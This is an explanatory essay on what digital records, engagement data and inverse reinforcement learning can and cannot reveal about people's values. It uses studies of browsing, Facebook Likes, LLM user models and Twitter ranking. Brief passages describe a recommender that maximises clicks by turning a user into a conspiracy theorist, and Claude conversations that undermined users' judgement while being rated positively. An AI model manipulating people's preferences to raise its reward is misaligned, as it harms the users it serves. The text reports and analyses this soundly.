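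Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours*, applied this design to 7,633 Americans. Participants completed a version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire covering Schwartz's ten original values, and a second questionnaire on five moral concerns, such as care and loyalty. They also let the researchers log a month of their web browsing on a computer, or their browsing and app use on a phone. For each value, the researchers split people at the median into a high half and a low half. They represented each person's records by how often the person visited each site or used each app. They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on four fifths of the people and tested it on the rest, repeating this until each fifth had served as the test set.

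For each value, they measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random person from the high half above a random person from the low half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| What the model predicted | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.90 |
| Whether the person is a parent | 0.72 |
| Age, in six bands | 0.71 |
| Five moral concerns | 0.58 (fairness) to 0.67 (purity) |
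| Ten values | 0.56 (benevolence) to 0.62 (universalism) |

The figure for hedonism was 0.60, meaning that, given one person who scored high on hedonism and one who scored low, the model would correctly tell which was which six times out of ten. If scores and predictions both follow bell curves, the range for the ten values corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.13 to 0.27.

Even these figures slightly overstate performance, because they take the best of four models for each value. The model based on computer browsing, which had the most participants, scored from 0.54 to 0.59.

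The models may have partly been detecting age. The same kinds of records separated people under 49 from people over 49 with an AUROC of 0.86. Using Snapchat, an app popular with 18- to 24-year-olds, was among the strongest signs of high openness to change and low conservation. Visits to the website of AARP, an organisation for older Americans, were associated with valuing security. Comparing these models with one that used only age and gender would show how much the browsing data added. Other signs were more directly connected to what they predicted. For example, people who opened a Bible app tended to score high on conformity, and people who visited the petition site change.org tended to score high on care and fairness.

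Kalimeri and colleagues suggest that values are visible only on particular occasions, and more clearly in what people write than in which sites they visit. This is plausible, but the comparison they give offers little support. A 2014 study by Chen and colleagues predicted values from the words people used on social media, with an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.61 for hedonism and the four broad groups of values.

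### Facebook Likes

The famous studies of Facebook Likes reported stronger results than these, but mostly for things other than values. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, built a table of 58,466 users and the 55,814 pages and other items they had liked. They compressed it to 100 numbers per person and used these to predict what each person had reported in profiles and tests, which didn't measure values. The model's AUROC was 0.95 for distinguishing Black from white Americans, 0.93 for men from women, and 0.85 for Democrats from Republicans. Personality was harder to predict, with a correlation of 0.43 for openness to experience, the most predictable of the five traits. The correlation for satisfaction with life was only 0.17.

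*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015) used Facebook Likes and personality questionnaires from 86,220 volunteers. The program's predictions correlated at 0.56 with people's own answers, compared with 0.49 for ratings by their Facebook friends. The study also included predictions of Schwartz's values, but Kalimeri and colleagues note that those results appeared only in the supplementary information and that accuracy was low. The finding that a computer can judge people better than their friends do therefore applies to their personality, not their values.

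*Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis of social media studies in which the average correlations for personality were more modest, from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Extraverts leave fairly direct evidence because they call, meet and message more people, but someone who cares about fairness might show it by reporting a colleague, splitting a bill or keeping quiet, depending on the situation. Phone records have a similar limitation. *Everyday Smartphone Behaviors Predict Life Outcomes* found them particularly useful for predicting outcomes with visible signs, such as compulsive phone use and substance abuse, whereas personality traits were better at predicting wellbeing.

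### What the predictor inherits from the questionnaire

Even a perfect predictor of this kind would only reproduce people's questionnaire scores. The program learns which records go with high benevolence scores, but it never has access to how much Joan values benevolence. If people exaggerate their benevolence to look good, it learns to predict the exaggeration too.

*The Measurement-Entitlement Gap* (2026), an article on inference from digital records, describes an invasive proxy paradox. A company might present monitoring as more objective than asking people, but its scores get their meaning from what people said when asked. The company has collected far more data about people without gaining an independent way to find out what they value.

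A predictor trained on thousands of people might be better than the questionnaire, because random errors in their answers tend to cancel out. The 2015 study provides some evidence for this, since judgements based on Likes predicted some life outcomes better than people's own personality scores did. But Likes may predict an outcome such as drug use directly, without revealing more about personality. And errors that most people share, such as exaggerating their benevolence, don't cancel out.

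Comparisons with retest reliability can also make a predictor look closer to the best possible accuracy than it is. Kosinski and colleagues report that predictions from Likes correlated at 0.43 with openness scores, close to the questionnaire's retest reliability of 0.50, and conclude that Likes are roughly as informative as the test. That is fair if the aim is to predict someone's next test score. But retest reliability is a correlation between two noisy scores. If the trait is stable, a perfect measure of it would correlate at √0.50, or about 0.71, with a single noisy score, and the predictions from Likes were well below that. Predictions of values have been even weaker.

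### Running accounts of a user

Language models can interpret device records without training on questionnaire scores. Koo and colleagues point out that drawing conclusions from everyday data used to require complex models that platforms built for their own purposes, such as targeting advertisements. People can now have a general-purpose model interpret their own records.

Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, describe a system that watches a person's screen or reads their email and keeps a running list of statements about them. It works in three steps:

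1. A language model turns each new observation into statements, such as "the user is preparing for a friend's wedding". It gives each one a reason, a confidence score and an estimate of how quickly it will go out of date.
2. The system searches its list for related statements, favouring recent ones.
3. The model compares the new statements with the related old ones, then rewrites them and adjusts their confidence.

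The second step multiplies a statement's relevance by exp(−2α · age), where age is in days and α is how quickly the statement goes out of date. Even with α at 0.1, a statement keeps only a quarter of its relevance after a week. This suits an assistant that tracks Joan's current work, but it suits values less well, because a value that shows up in her records once a year, such as in a charity donation, would be hard to retrieve a few months later.

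The third step can introduce an interpretation that no single record supports. In one example, the system logged that a user periodically viewed ice cream recipes while writing, and that he had sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, each with a confidence of 6 out of 10. It combined these into the statement that he "is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. The user, who was the paper's first author, confirms that he procrastinates this way, but the same records would fit someone planning a dessert for an office party.

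Shaikh and colleagues tested the system on the last 200 emails of each of 18 people, who judged 76% of its statements about them accurate. In a second test, the system monitored five people's screens for five days, and they judged 79% of its statements accurate. Most statements described someone's work, habits or current plans, but a few were about values. The system inferred that one person valued privacy. It inferred from emails about food deliveries that another valued convenience and would pay for it, but that person might have been ill or too busy to cook. The 76% covers statements of every kind, so the figure for values alone could be much lower. It also depends on people's own judgement of statements they had just read, which is weak evidence, for the same reasons as with the chat-based profiles.

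The system's confidence scores did slightly better than a constant confidence would have on email, and worse on screens. The researchers used the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where confidence runs from 0 to 1 and the outcome is 1 for an accurate statement and 0 for an inaccurate one. Lower is better. The system scored 0.17 on email, while giving every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored 0.76 × 0.24, or about 0.18. On screens it scored 0.28, compared with the 0.17 it would have got by always answering 0.79. It did worse mainly because its confidence was too low, which Shaikh and colleagues consider safer than overconfidence. The confidence scores could still help to rank statements, since people judged every email statement with a confidence of 10 to be accurate.

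*SensorPersona* (2026) builds a similar description from a phone's sensors. A language model then checks whether the statements match how participants described themselves. Like the screen-based system, SensorPersona describes a person's habits and traits in general and doesn't score the person on a list of values. Neither test shows whether language models would infer values from device records better than the older predictors.

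### What a record leaves out

*The Measurement-Entitlement Gap* argues that a digital record is distinct from both the behaviour that produced it and the trait someone infers from it. It describes four gaps between a person and a claim about them, and all four apply to Joan's news reading.

| Gap | What it separates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | What Joan did and what her phone stored | She fell asleep with the feed open, and the log shows an hour of use |
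| Representation | What the phone stored and what the program receives | The program gets the number of visits to a news site, without the articles |
| Proxy label | The value and the score used in training | The program learned from questionnaire scores, including any exaggeration |
| Interpretation | The program's output and the claim about Joan | "Likely to score high on security" becomes "Joan values security" |

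The examples of recording and representation are realistic. Kalimeri and colleagues counted an app as in use whenever it was open on the screen, even if the person wasn't using it. To protect privacy, they stored only the names of websites, so two people who spent ten minutes on Wikipedia would have the same record whatever they read.

A fuller log would still not record Joan's intention. *The Measurement-Entitlement Gap* gives the example of an employee who is slow to reply to a message. She may be unmotivated, overworked, concentrating, ill or in another time zone, or her notifications may have failed. The log also omits the options Joan never had. If her feed showed her only election stories one evening, her reading them is weak evidence of what she would have picked from a wider selection. And if her nephew watches cartoons on her tablet, the viewing history mixes two people's tastes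 under one name.

Missing records of activity away from the device can distort a profile more than any of this. Joan told an interviewer that she likes newspapers and the radio because they come to an end. A paper newspaper and a kitchen radio leave no digital record, so a profile built from her phone would describe her as a devoted user of the one source she complains about. Some of the people who tried the screen-based system noticed the same problem. One said that the emails in the shared account were "not representative of my life", and another regretted that the system couldn't capture what happened on a phone. Records can also include things the person never did. The system based one statement, with fairly high confidence, on a phishing email someone had received.

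People who leave few records are the hardest to describe, and studies often exclude them. Kalimeri and colleagues dropped 446 participants, about 6% of the total, mostly because they had visited fewer than 30 sites. In a test of gender prediction, accuracy rose from about 70% to 80% as people's browsing increased. The published figures therefore describe fairly active users. A service that applied such a model to everyone would be less accurate for people who are rarely online. For them, a blank profile would be better than one filled with the average user's values.

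Watching people can also change what they do. Employees who know that their company scores their messages may sound more cheerful or move their complaints elsewhere. The effect may not last in less threatening settings. One person who tried the screen-based system wondered at first whether to be careful but stopped worrying after a day. Another remained aware of it throughout the study.

### Using records to decide when to ask

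Records can show when a question is worth asking, even if researchers infer no values from them. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension called BITE that uses records this way. Suppose Joan asks a chatbot where to go on holiday. BITE recognises the topic and prompts her to rate the answer for qualities such as usefulness, accuracy and trustworthiness. When a booking confirmation later arrives in her email, BITE prompts her to say whether she would still give the same ratings and requests her browsing history from the time in between. The history stays on her computer unless she agrees to share it.

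Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations with chatbots, and participants answered follow-up questions about 71 of them. Their trust ratings changed, mostly downwards, which they attributed to checking the chatbot's advice against other sources or reconsidering their options. The result for trust (p = 0.045) is only suggestive because the study was so small and participants rated several qualities.

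BITE asks people what they think of a chatbot's answer, not what they value, but its approach could be adapted. If Joan's phone recorded that she had read the news until one in the morning, it could ask her the next day what she had wanted from reading it and whether she was glad she had stayed up. The record would only have to be accurate about the time, and Joan would supply the reason. She might invent one, as people in interviews sometimes do, but she would at least be explaining a particular night that she still remembered.

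### Exposing what people chose not to say

Device records reveal who people are much more accurately than what they value. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) compared four kinds of records donated by the same 212 people in India: ChatGPT conversations, Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories. A language model read each set of records and guessed the person's characteristics. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of the model's guesses for a category that were right with the share of people in that category it identified.

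| Characteristic | Google searches | YouTube searches | YouTube viewing | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Religion | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Education | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Income | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Age | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Vote in 2024 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

No single type of record was best for predicting every characteristic. Searches were best for religion and income, perhaps because people search for exactly what they need, while conversations were better for age, education and voting. Viewing histories were usually the least informative. The gender scores are less impressive than they look because 174 of the 212 people were men, so labelling everyone a man would have scored about 0.74.

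Removing what people say about themselves gives limited protection. In a larger group of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, Zaman and Garimella deleted the ChatGPT messages they had flagged as explicitly revealing characteristics such as age, gender or religion. The model still identified country and gender, with F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.76. When its answer for either was correct and didn't later change, it had typically needed only the first 5% of the messages to reach it.

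The model tended to take technical questions as a sign that the user was male, Western and young. It correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, and it put all 59 people aged 45 or over in a younger age group. An assistant that made the same errors might give a Nigerian engineer in her fifties advice meant for a young American man.

Avoiding a subject doesn't keep it private either. In the Facebook study, the model distinguished gay from straight men with an accuracy of 0.88, although fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay group. It relied on more popular but only weakly informative pages, such as one for Britney Spears. Kosinski and colleagues warn that such a prediction could endanger someone even if it is wrong. Private details can also be inferred from the data of a person's contacts, even if that person has never joined the network.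 CREST, a British security research centre, calls this "shadow profiling".

A company with Joan's search history does not necessarily know her values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used demographic details to steer a model towards people's value profiles, and the details added almost nothing. A system could therefore violate Joan's privacy by inferring her religion and still be wrong about how much tradition matters to her.

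Consent is difficult because Joan can't foresee what someone might later infer from a year of her browsing, whereas she can read each question in a questionnaire before answering it. *The Measurement-Entitlement Gap* therefore distinguishes permission to record an event, to access the record, to infer something from it, and to use the inference for a particular purpose. BITE requests access to a stated period when it becomes relevant. This is better than a single blanket agreement, but it doesn't settle what researchers may infer later.

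The screen-based system includes a filter meant to block observations the user wouldn't want kept. Participants flagged 7 of the 180 email statements they reviewed as violating their privacy preferences. One was surprised to see friends mentioned by name, and the friends had not agreed to take part. Shaikh and colleagues recommend running such systems on the user's own computer or on private infrastructure. This keeps the records away from advertisers but doesn't help users who would rather not see the conclusions. Still, two of the five people whose screens were monitored wanted to keep using the system because its suggestions had been useful.

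*The Measurement-Entitlement Gap* proposes choosing the least intrusive method that provides evidence good enough for the purpose. By this standard, logging Joan's browsing for a month to estimate her values is hard to justify when she could complete the questionnaire in under ten minutes. Logging is easier to justify when the question is about behaviour, such as how late she stays up, because she may not remember that accurately and her phone records it.

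## When behaviour departs from what people endorse

Joan's phone can record how late she stays up, but not whether she approves of it. An endorsed preference is one that a person still stands by after thinking about it. People act on many preferences they don't endorse, and a log records those actions along with all the others.

### Revealed preference

Economists have a standard way of inferring preferences from choices. If Joan buys a newspaper when she could have bought a magazine for the same price, she has revealed that she prefers the newspaper. Paul Samuelson introduced this idea in 1938 because he wanted a theory of demand that didn't depend on measuring anyone's satisfaction. The theory requires only that Joan's choices be consistent, so if she picks the newspaper when she could have had the magazine, she shouldn't pick the magazine on another day when she could equally have had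 the newspaper. When someone's choices never contradict each other, directly or through a chain of comparisons, an economist can give every option a number such that the person always chooses the available option with the highest number. These numbers help predict what the person will buy when prices change.

Consistency doesn't show that a person's choices serve their values. A smoker who buys a packet every morning is consistent whether he enjoys smoking or wishes he had never started. To conclude from his purchases that he is getting what he wants, an economist has to assume that people choose what they would want on reflection.

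Online platforms routinely assume that users' behaviour shows what they want, according to Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of reach. A host who considers only how much the guest has eaten will refill the bowl in either case.

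### Two selves sharing a session

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan turn the party into a mathematical model. A user reads a stream of items, one after another, and two selves share control of when to stop. The impulsive self reacts first. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides. The model has four variables:

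- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in the time an item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which the paper calls moreishness.

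On average, the reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items. This gives

items read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the reflective self = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self can foresee all this, so the user opens the app only if she expects the value to be positive.

Suppose the company behind Joan's news feed tests two changes to it, and W is 1.

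| Feed | v | q | p | Items read | Value to Joan's reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current feed | 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| More gossip | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| More in-depth reporting | 3 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 + 1 = 9 | 16 − 1 = 15 |

Both changes lengthen Joan's session from six items to nine, so they would look equally successful in the company's log. But the gossip has taken away most of what she got from the feed, while the reporting has given her more.

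If the company made the gossip feed even harder to stop reading, Joan's sessions would grow to ten items when p reached 5/6, and the feed would then have zero value to her reflective self. If p rose any further, she would stop opening the app. The company would see her reading time rise steadily until she quit, a pattern that Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey".

The company in this model wants to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay. A browser plug-in that reordered Joan's feed for her benefit would make the same mistake if it could learn only from her activity, and so could an AI assistant.

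### When longer use does signal value

If p is 0, Joan reads only while her reflective self is interested, and the usual assumption works much better. More generally, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that choosing the content with the longest sessions is close to the best choice for users when none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable per item.

The second condition matters even for someone with perfect self-control. Joan may watch all twelve videos in a series on fixing a tap because she still doesn't know how to fix it, when one short video would have been enough. She chose to watch each one, but the series was worse for her than the short video would have been.

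A company can't tell from session lengths alone whether these conditions hold, but it can ask some of its users. In the example, Joan read nine items on each feed, but wanted to read about five on the gossip feed and about eight on the in-depth feed. The number of unwanted items is p/(1 − p), so the company can estimate p from her answer. The company could also ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish.

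Minimising regret isn't the right goal for an app either, because someone who never opens it has nothing to regret. Some content is both more enjoyable and harder to stop consuming, so a person might accept a few wasted minutes for the sake of the time they enjoy.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

The model shows that engagement and reflective preference could differ, but it includes no data on whether they do. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) looked for a difference on Twitter. The platform's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely a user was to engage with them, for instance by replying or by lingering for at least two minutes.

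In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. In Twitter's own experiments, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the platform, which a company relying on revealed preference would have read as approval.

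A difference of 0.18 standard deviations is small. If the ratings followed bell curves, someone comparing a random political tweet from each timeline would prefer the chronological one about 55% of the time. Since the algorithm did slightly better overall, engagement evidently carries some information about what people want. The audit suggests engagement is least reliable for content that makes people angry. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere.

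Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline of the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's timeline, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

This may be partly because the pool was small, with about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by the algorithm, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose from. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the timeline contained much less hostility towards opponents without showing people more tweets from their own side.

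The audit measured preferences rather than values, but it shows that a profile built from Twitter engagement would misstate some of what people say they want.

### Use that people would rather end

People can also use a service willingly, with no lapse of self-control, and still wish it didn't exist. Bursztyn and colleagues found that students who use TikTok or Instagram would pay to have everyone stop using the platform.

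A student can use Instagram every day and still want it closed for everyone, because she can only decide whether to leave by herself. Suppose that being on Instagram with everyone else is worth 3 to her, being the only one off it is worth 1, and nobody being on it is worth 5. She will use it every day, but she would give up as much as 2 to have it closed for everyone. Her daily use shows that she prefers being on it to leaving alone, but it can't show that she would most prefer nobody being on it, because she can't choose that outcome herself.

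Under the two-selves model, her decision to open the app would be a sign that she expects to benefit, and in a sense she does. But the benefit depends on W, the value of her alternatives, which other people's use of the app has lowered. Her payment to end the service is better evidence of what she endorses than the hours she spends on it, though it doesn't show which value is at stake.

### Wellbeing is a separate question

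Two recent studies of AI assistants measured people's wellbeing, which bears only indirectly on their values. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) found that wellbeing was generally more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude. The company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September, and compared their answers with their usage data.

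*Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that minutes of use, days of use and number of conversations on Claude.ai had almost no relationship with any of four measures of wellbeing. Using AI deliberately, rather than out of habit, correlated with all four.

| Measure of wellbeing | Correlation with deliberate use |
|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | 0.36 |
| Relationships | 0.29 |
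| Capabilities | 0.21 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 |

Even the highest of these correlations accounts for only about 13% of the variation between people. The comparison with amount of use is also somewhat biased in favour of deliberate use. People reported both their deliberateness and their wellbeing in the same survey, so those who tend to describe themselves favourably would score higher on both. The amount of use came from logs, which that tendency doesn't affect. Anthropic cautions that the study can't show what causes what, and it wrote its own survey questions instead of using validated scales.

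Although 86% of participants called their use of AI a deliberate choice, 38% said they sometimes reached for it out of habit. Usage logs don't distinguish deliberate use from habit, so even people who mostly use AI deliberately will leave some records that are weak evidence of what they value.

An experiment can give stronger evidence of cause and effect. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for fourteen days or one day. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. A browser extension blocked more than thirty AI services and checked for messages sent from other devices.

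People who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. There was no significant effect on mood or broader psychological wellbeing. The effect on loneliness did not depend on how long people normally spent on AI each day, but it was larger for people who had had their accounts longer.

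The effect is small, and about 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The study also left out people who would have needed more than $40 a week to give up AI.

Zhao and colleagues' results don't show that the participants had been using AI against their values, since someone may knowingly accept a little loneliness in return for finishing her work. To learn about a participant's values, the researchers could have told her about the effect on loneliness and asked whether she wanted to change anything. If she had then decided to keep consulting colleagues instead of ChatGPT, her decision would have been evidence of what she endorses.

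### When the ranking changes the evidence

A ranking system also affects the behaviour it learns from. Suppose Joan clicks on 20% of the political stories she sees and 20% of the cookery stories. Her first few clicks happen to be on political stories, so her feed starts showing her 80 political stories for every 20 about cookery. She then clicks on 16 political stories for every 4 about cookery. A program that measures interest by counting clicks would rate her interest in politics as four times her interest in cookery, and would show her even more political stories.

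Dividing the clicks by the number of stories shown would fix this error, but it wouldn't help if the feed had changed Joan's habits. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts that appear in their timelines, so over time the algorithm influences even the chronological timeline it is compared with. Writers may also produce more of whatever the algorithm rewards. It is less certain whether ranking changes people's attitudes. Milli and colleagues discuss an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political camps.

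If a system can change what someone wants, then training it to satisfy her may reward it for doing so. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, work this out with a model in which a person's current state of mind, θ, determines how she evaluates each action. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks over time are in effect maximising

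R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + …

Here aₜ is the system's action at step t, and R(θₜ, aₜ) is how the person evaluates that action given θₜ, her state of mind at that step. The system's actions can change θ, so it can raise the total either by giving her what she wants or by making her easier to please.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially hates them, so the first one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores +100. Over ten steps the total is 800, and for any period longer than two steps the system does best by always showing him conspiracy theories. By Bob's original standards, the same ten steps would have scored −1,000.

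Bob's clicks would accurately reflect what he now prefers, and a profile based on them would predict his next click well. But those clicks would not be evidence that the system had served him all along.

On-the-spot ratings can have a similar problem. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations to measure how often AI undermined people's judgement about their beliefs, values or actions. According to The Decoder, the people affected initially rated these conversations positively. A system trained on those ratings would learn to treat the harmful conversations as successful.

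Measuring Bob's preferences once, before the system has any influence, doesn't fully solve the problem, because if he were already a conspiracy theorist by then, the system would keep him one. Similarly, a therapy chatbot's user might start out approving of his unhealthy thoughts. If the chatbot always followed those initial preferences, it would encourage the thoughts, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

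Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and find that each either permits influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that the system can hardly do anything. We can't tell from the numbers in Bob's example that the influence was bad, because they would be the same for a man who hated exercise until someone got him to try it. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

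### The case for behaviour

People can state an ideal without giving anything up for it, as Joan does when she says in a survey that sleep matters to her. Behaviour can correct a flattering self-description, especially when someone repeatedly makes the same sacrifice in different circumstances. If Joan has turned down evening work and left parties early for years to get enough sleep, those choices already show that she values it, and her survey answer adds little.

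The experiment with ChatGPT users may include an example. Two weeks after it ended, people who had given up AI for the longer period reported spending much less time on it than the one-day group did. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in time spent or number of messages. The self-reports covered more people and other AI services, so both results could be accurate. Or some people may have described the habits they hoped to have.

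Defenders of revealed preference can also question why reflective preferences should take priority. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that these are the person's real preferences, but they can reflect snobbery. Joan may say that she wants less gossip because she thinks a serious person should, even though half an hour of it is the most relaxing part of her day. A system that followed her stated preference would deprive her of something she enjoys for the sake of an ideal she has never acted on.

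Behaviour shouldn't be dismissed, but viewing time is still a poor measure of value. Repeatedly paying for something isn't enough evidence either, since a smoker who wishes he had never started still buys cigarettes every day. It helps to know whether he made the choice while the temptation was in front of him. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open an app, but often doesn't control whether to continue. Someone who avoids an app for weeks and then spends three hours on it therefore gives different evidence from someone who opens it for ten minutes on each of eighteen days, although the total time is the same.

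Choices people make in advance to restrict themselves are even more informative. Suppose Joan sets her phone one afternoon to lock the feed at eleven, then overrides the lock at half past. Her two choices conflict, and the later one isn't necessarily a better guide to what she values. If she sets the lock again every afternoon for a month, she is repeatedly giving up something she enjoys, which supports what she said about sleep. If her phone offers the lock every week and she always declines, her late nights look more like a choice she is content with, unless she has a reason to keep the feed open, such as an election or a sick relative.

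## Why behaviour alone does not determine values

When Joan locks her news feed in the afternoon and overrides the lock at night, her phone records both choices but not whether either was a mistake. A system that infers values from actions needs another source for that judgement.

### Working backwards from actions

In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions earn the most reward, a number for how good each result is. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts from somebody's actions and looks for a reward that would make those actions sensible. Economists had been using very similar mathematics to infer preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026). The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that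 Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

The usual formula makes better actions exponentially more likely:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / σ)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward for taking action a in situation s, and V(s′) is the value of the situation that follows. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts, and σ sets how noisy the choices are. This extends Boltzmann rationality to include later consequences.

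Suppose reading the news at midnight is worth 3 to Joan right away and sleeping is worth 0. The next day is worth 4 if she is tired and 8 if she is rested, and γ is 0.9. Reading then scores 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6 and sleeping scores 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. If σ is 1, she would sleep on about 65% of nights. But she reads on nine nights out of ten, so the method would assign a higher value to reading, or a smaller penalty to being tired, than these numbers do.

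This conclusion depends on the formula's assumption that people's mistakes are random, with serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. As *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, a person who fitted the formula perfectly would also have to know exactly how good each action was. Economists usually read the same formula as involving no mistakes. In their version, Joan always does what is best for her, and her choices look random only because an observer can't see everything that affects them, such as her mood.

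Even if the formula is right, more than one reward can fit the same actions. A researcher could set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often Joan takes it, which would reproduce her behaviour perfectly without explaining it. More generally, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that researchers can add a bonus for entering a situation and subtract it on leaving without changing what the person should do. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that researchers can resolve this ambiguity, up to a constant, by watching someone in two sufficiently different environments. But the proof assumes that researchers already know how the person turns rewards into actions.

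### Planners and values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that knowledge. They describe a person as a pair. One half is a reward function R, which stands for what the person values. The other half is a planner p, the process that turns R into behaviour, including any biases and lapses. If π is the person's complete behaviour, meaning what they would do in every situation, then a pair is a possible explanation whenever

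p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any behaviour π and any values, some planner produces π when given those values. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the values it receives and always produces π.

To keep the example simple, suppose that Joan checks her phone every midnight. Each of these pairs predicts it.

| What Joan values | Her planner | What a helpful assistant would do |
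|---|---|---|
| News above sleep | Picks what she values more | Leave the feed open |
| Sleep above news | Picks what she values less | Lock the feed |
| Nothing | A fixed reflex: at midnight, check the phone | Nothing in particular |
| Sleep above news | Picks what she values more, except when the phone is within reach | Lock the feed |

The second row comes from the first by reversing both halves. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner −p as the one that does with any values what p would do with their opposites, so −p(R) = p(−R). Giving the reversed planner the reversed values therefore cancels out:

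−p(−R) = p(R) = π

The fourth row is the one many people would suspect, but it has no advantage over the others in explaining what Joan does.

An assistant that infers the wrong values could serve a person very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, however an assistant acts, it does at least half as badly as the worst possible assistant when judged by some values it can't rule out.

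Opposite values can produce the same act in ordinary people, not only in a planner that always picks the worse option. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand, which he can beat only if he holds two particular cards. She calls his bet. She may want his money and think he probably lacks those cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he has them. We could tell which she wants by watching how she plays when she knows Bob's hand, but only if we assume that she then acts sensibly on what she wants.

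### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists routinely face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest pair doesn't single out the intended one. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of Joan's behaviour is a million characters long. Any pair of planner and values that explains her behaviour can be turned into such a program by adding a few characters to run the planner on the values, so no pair can be much shorter than a million characters. The reflex pair is close to this minimum because it is the million-character program plus a short note that she values nothing.

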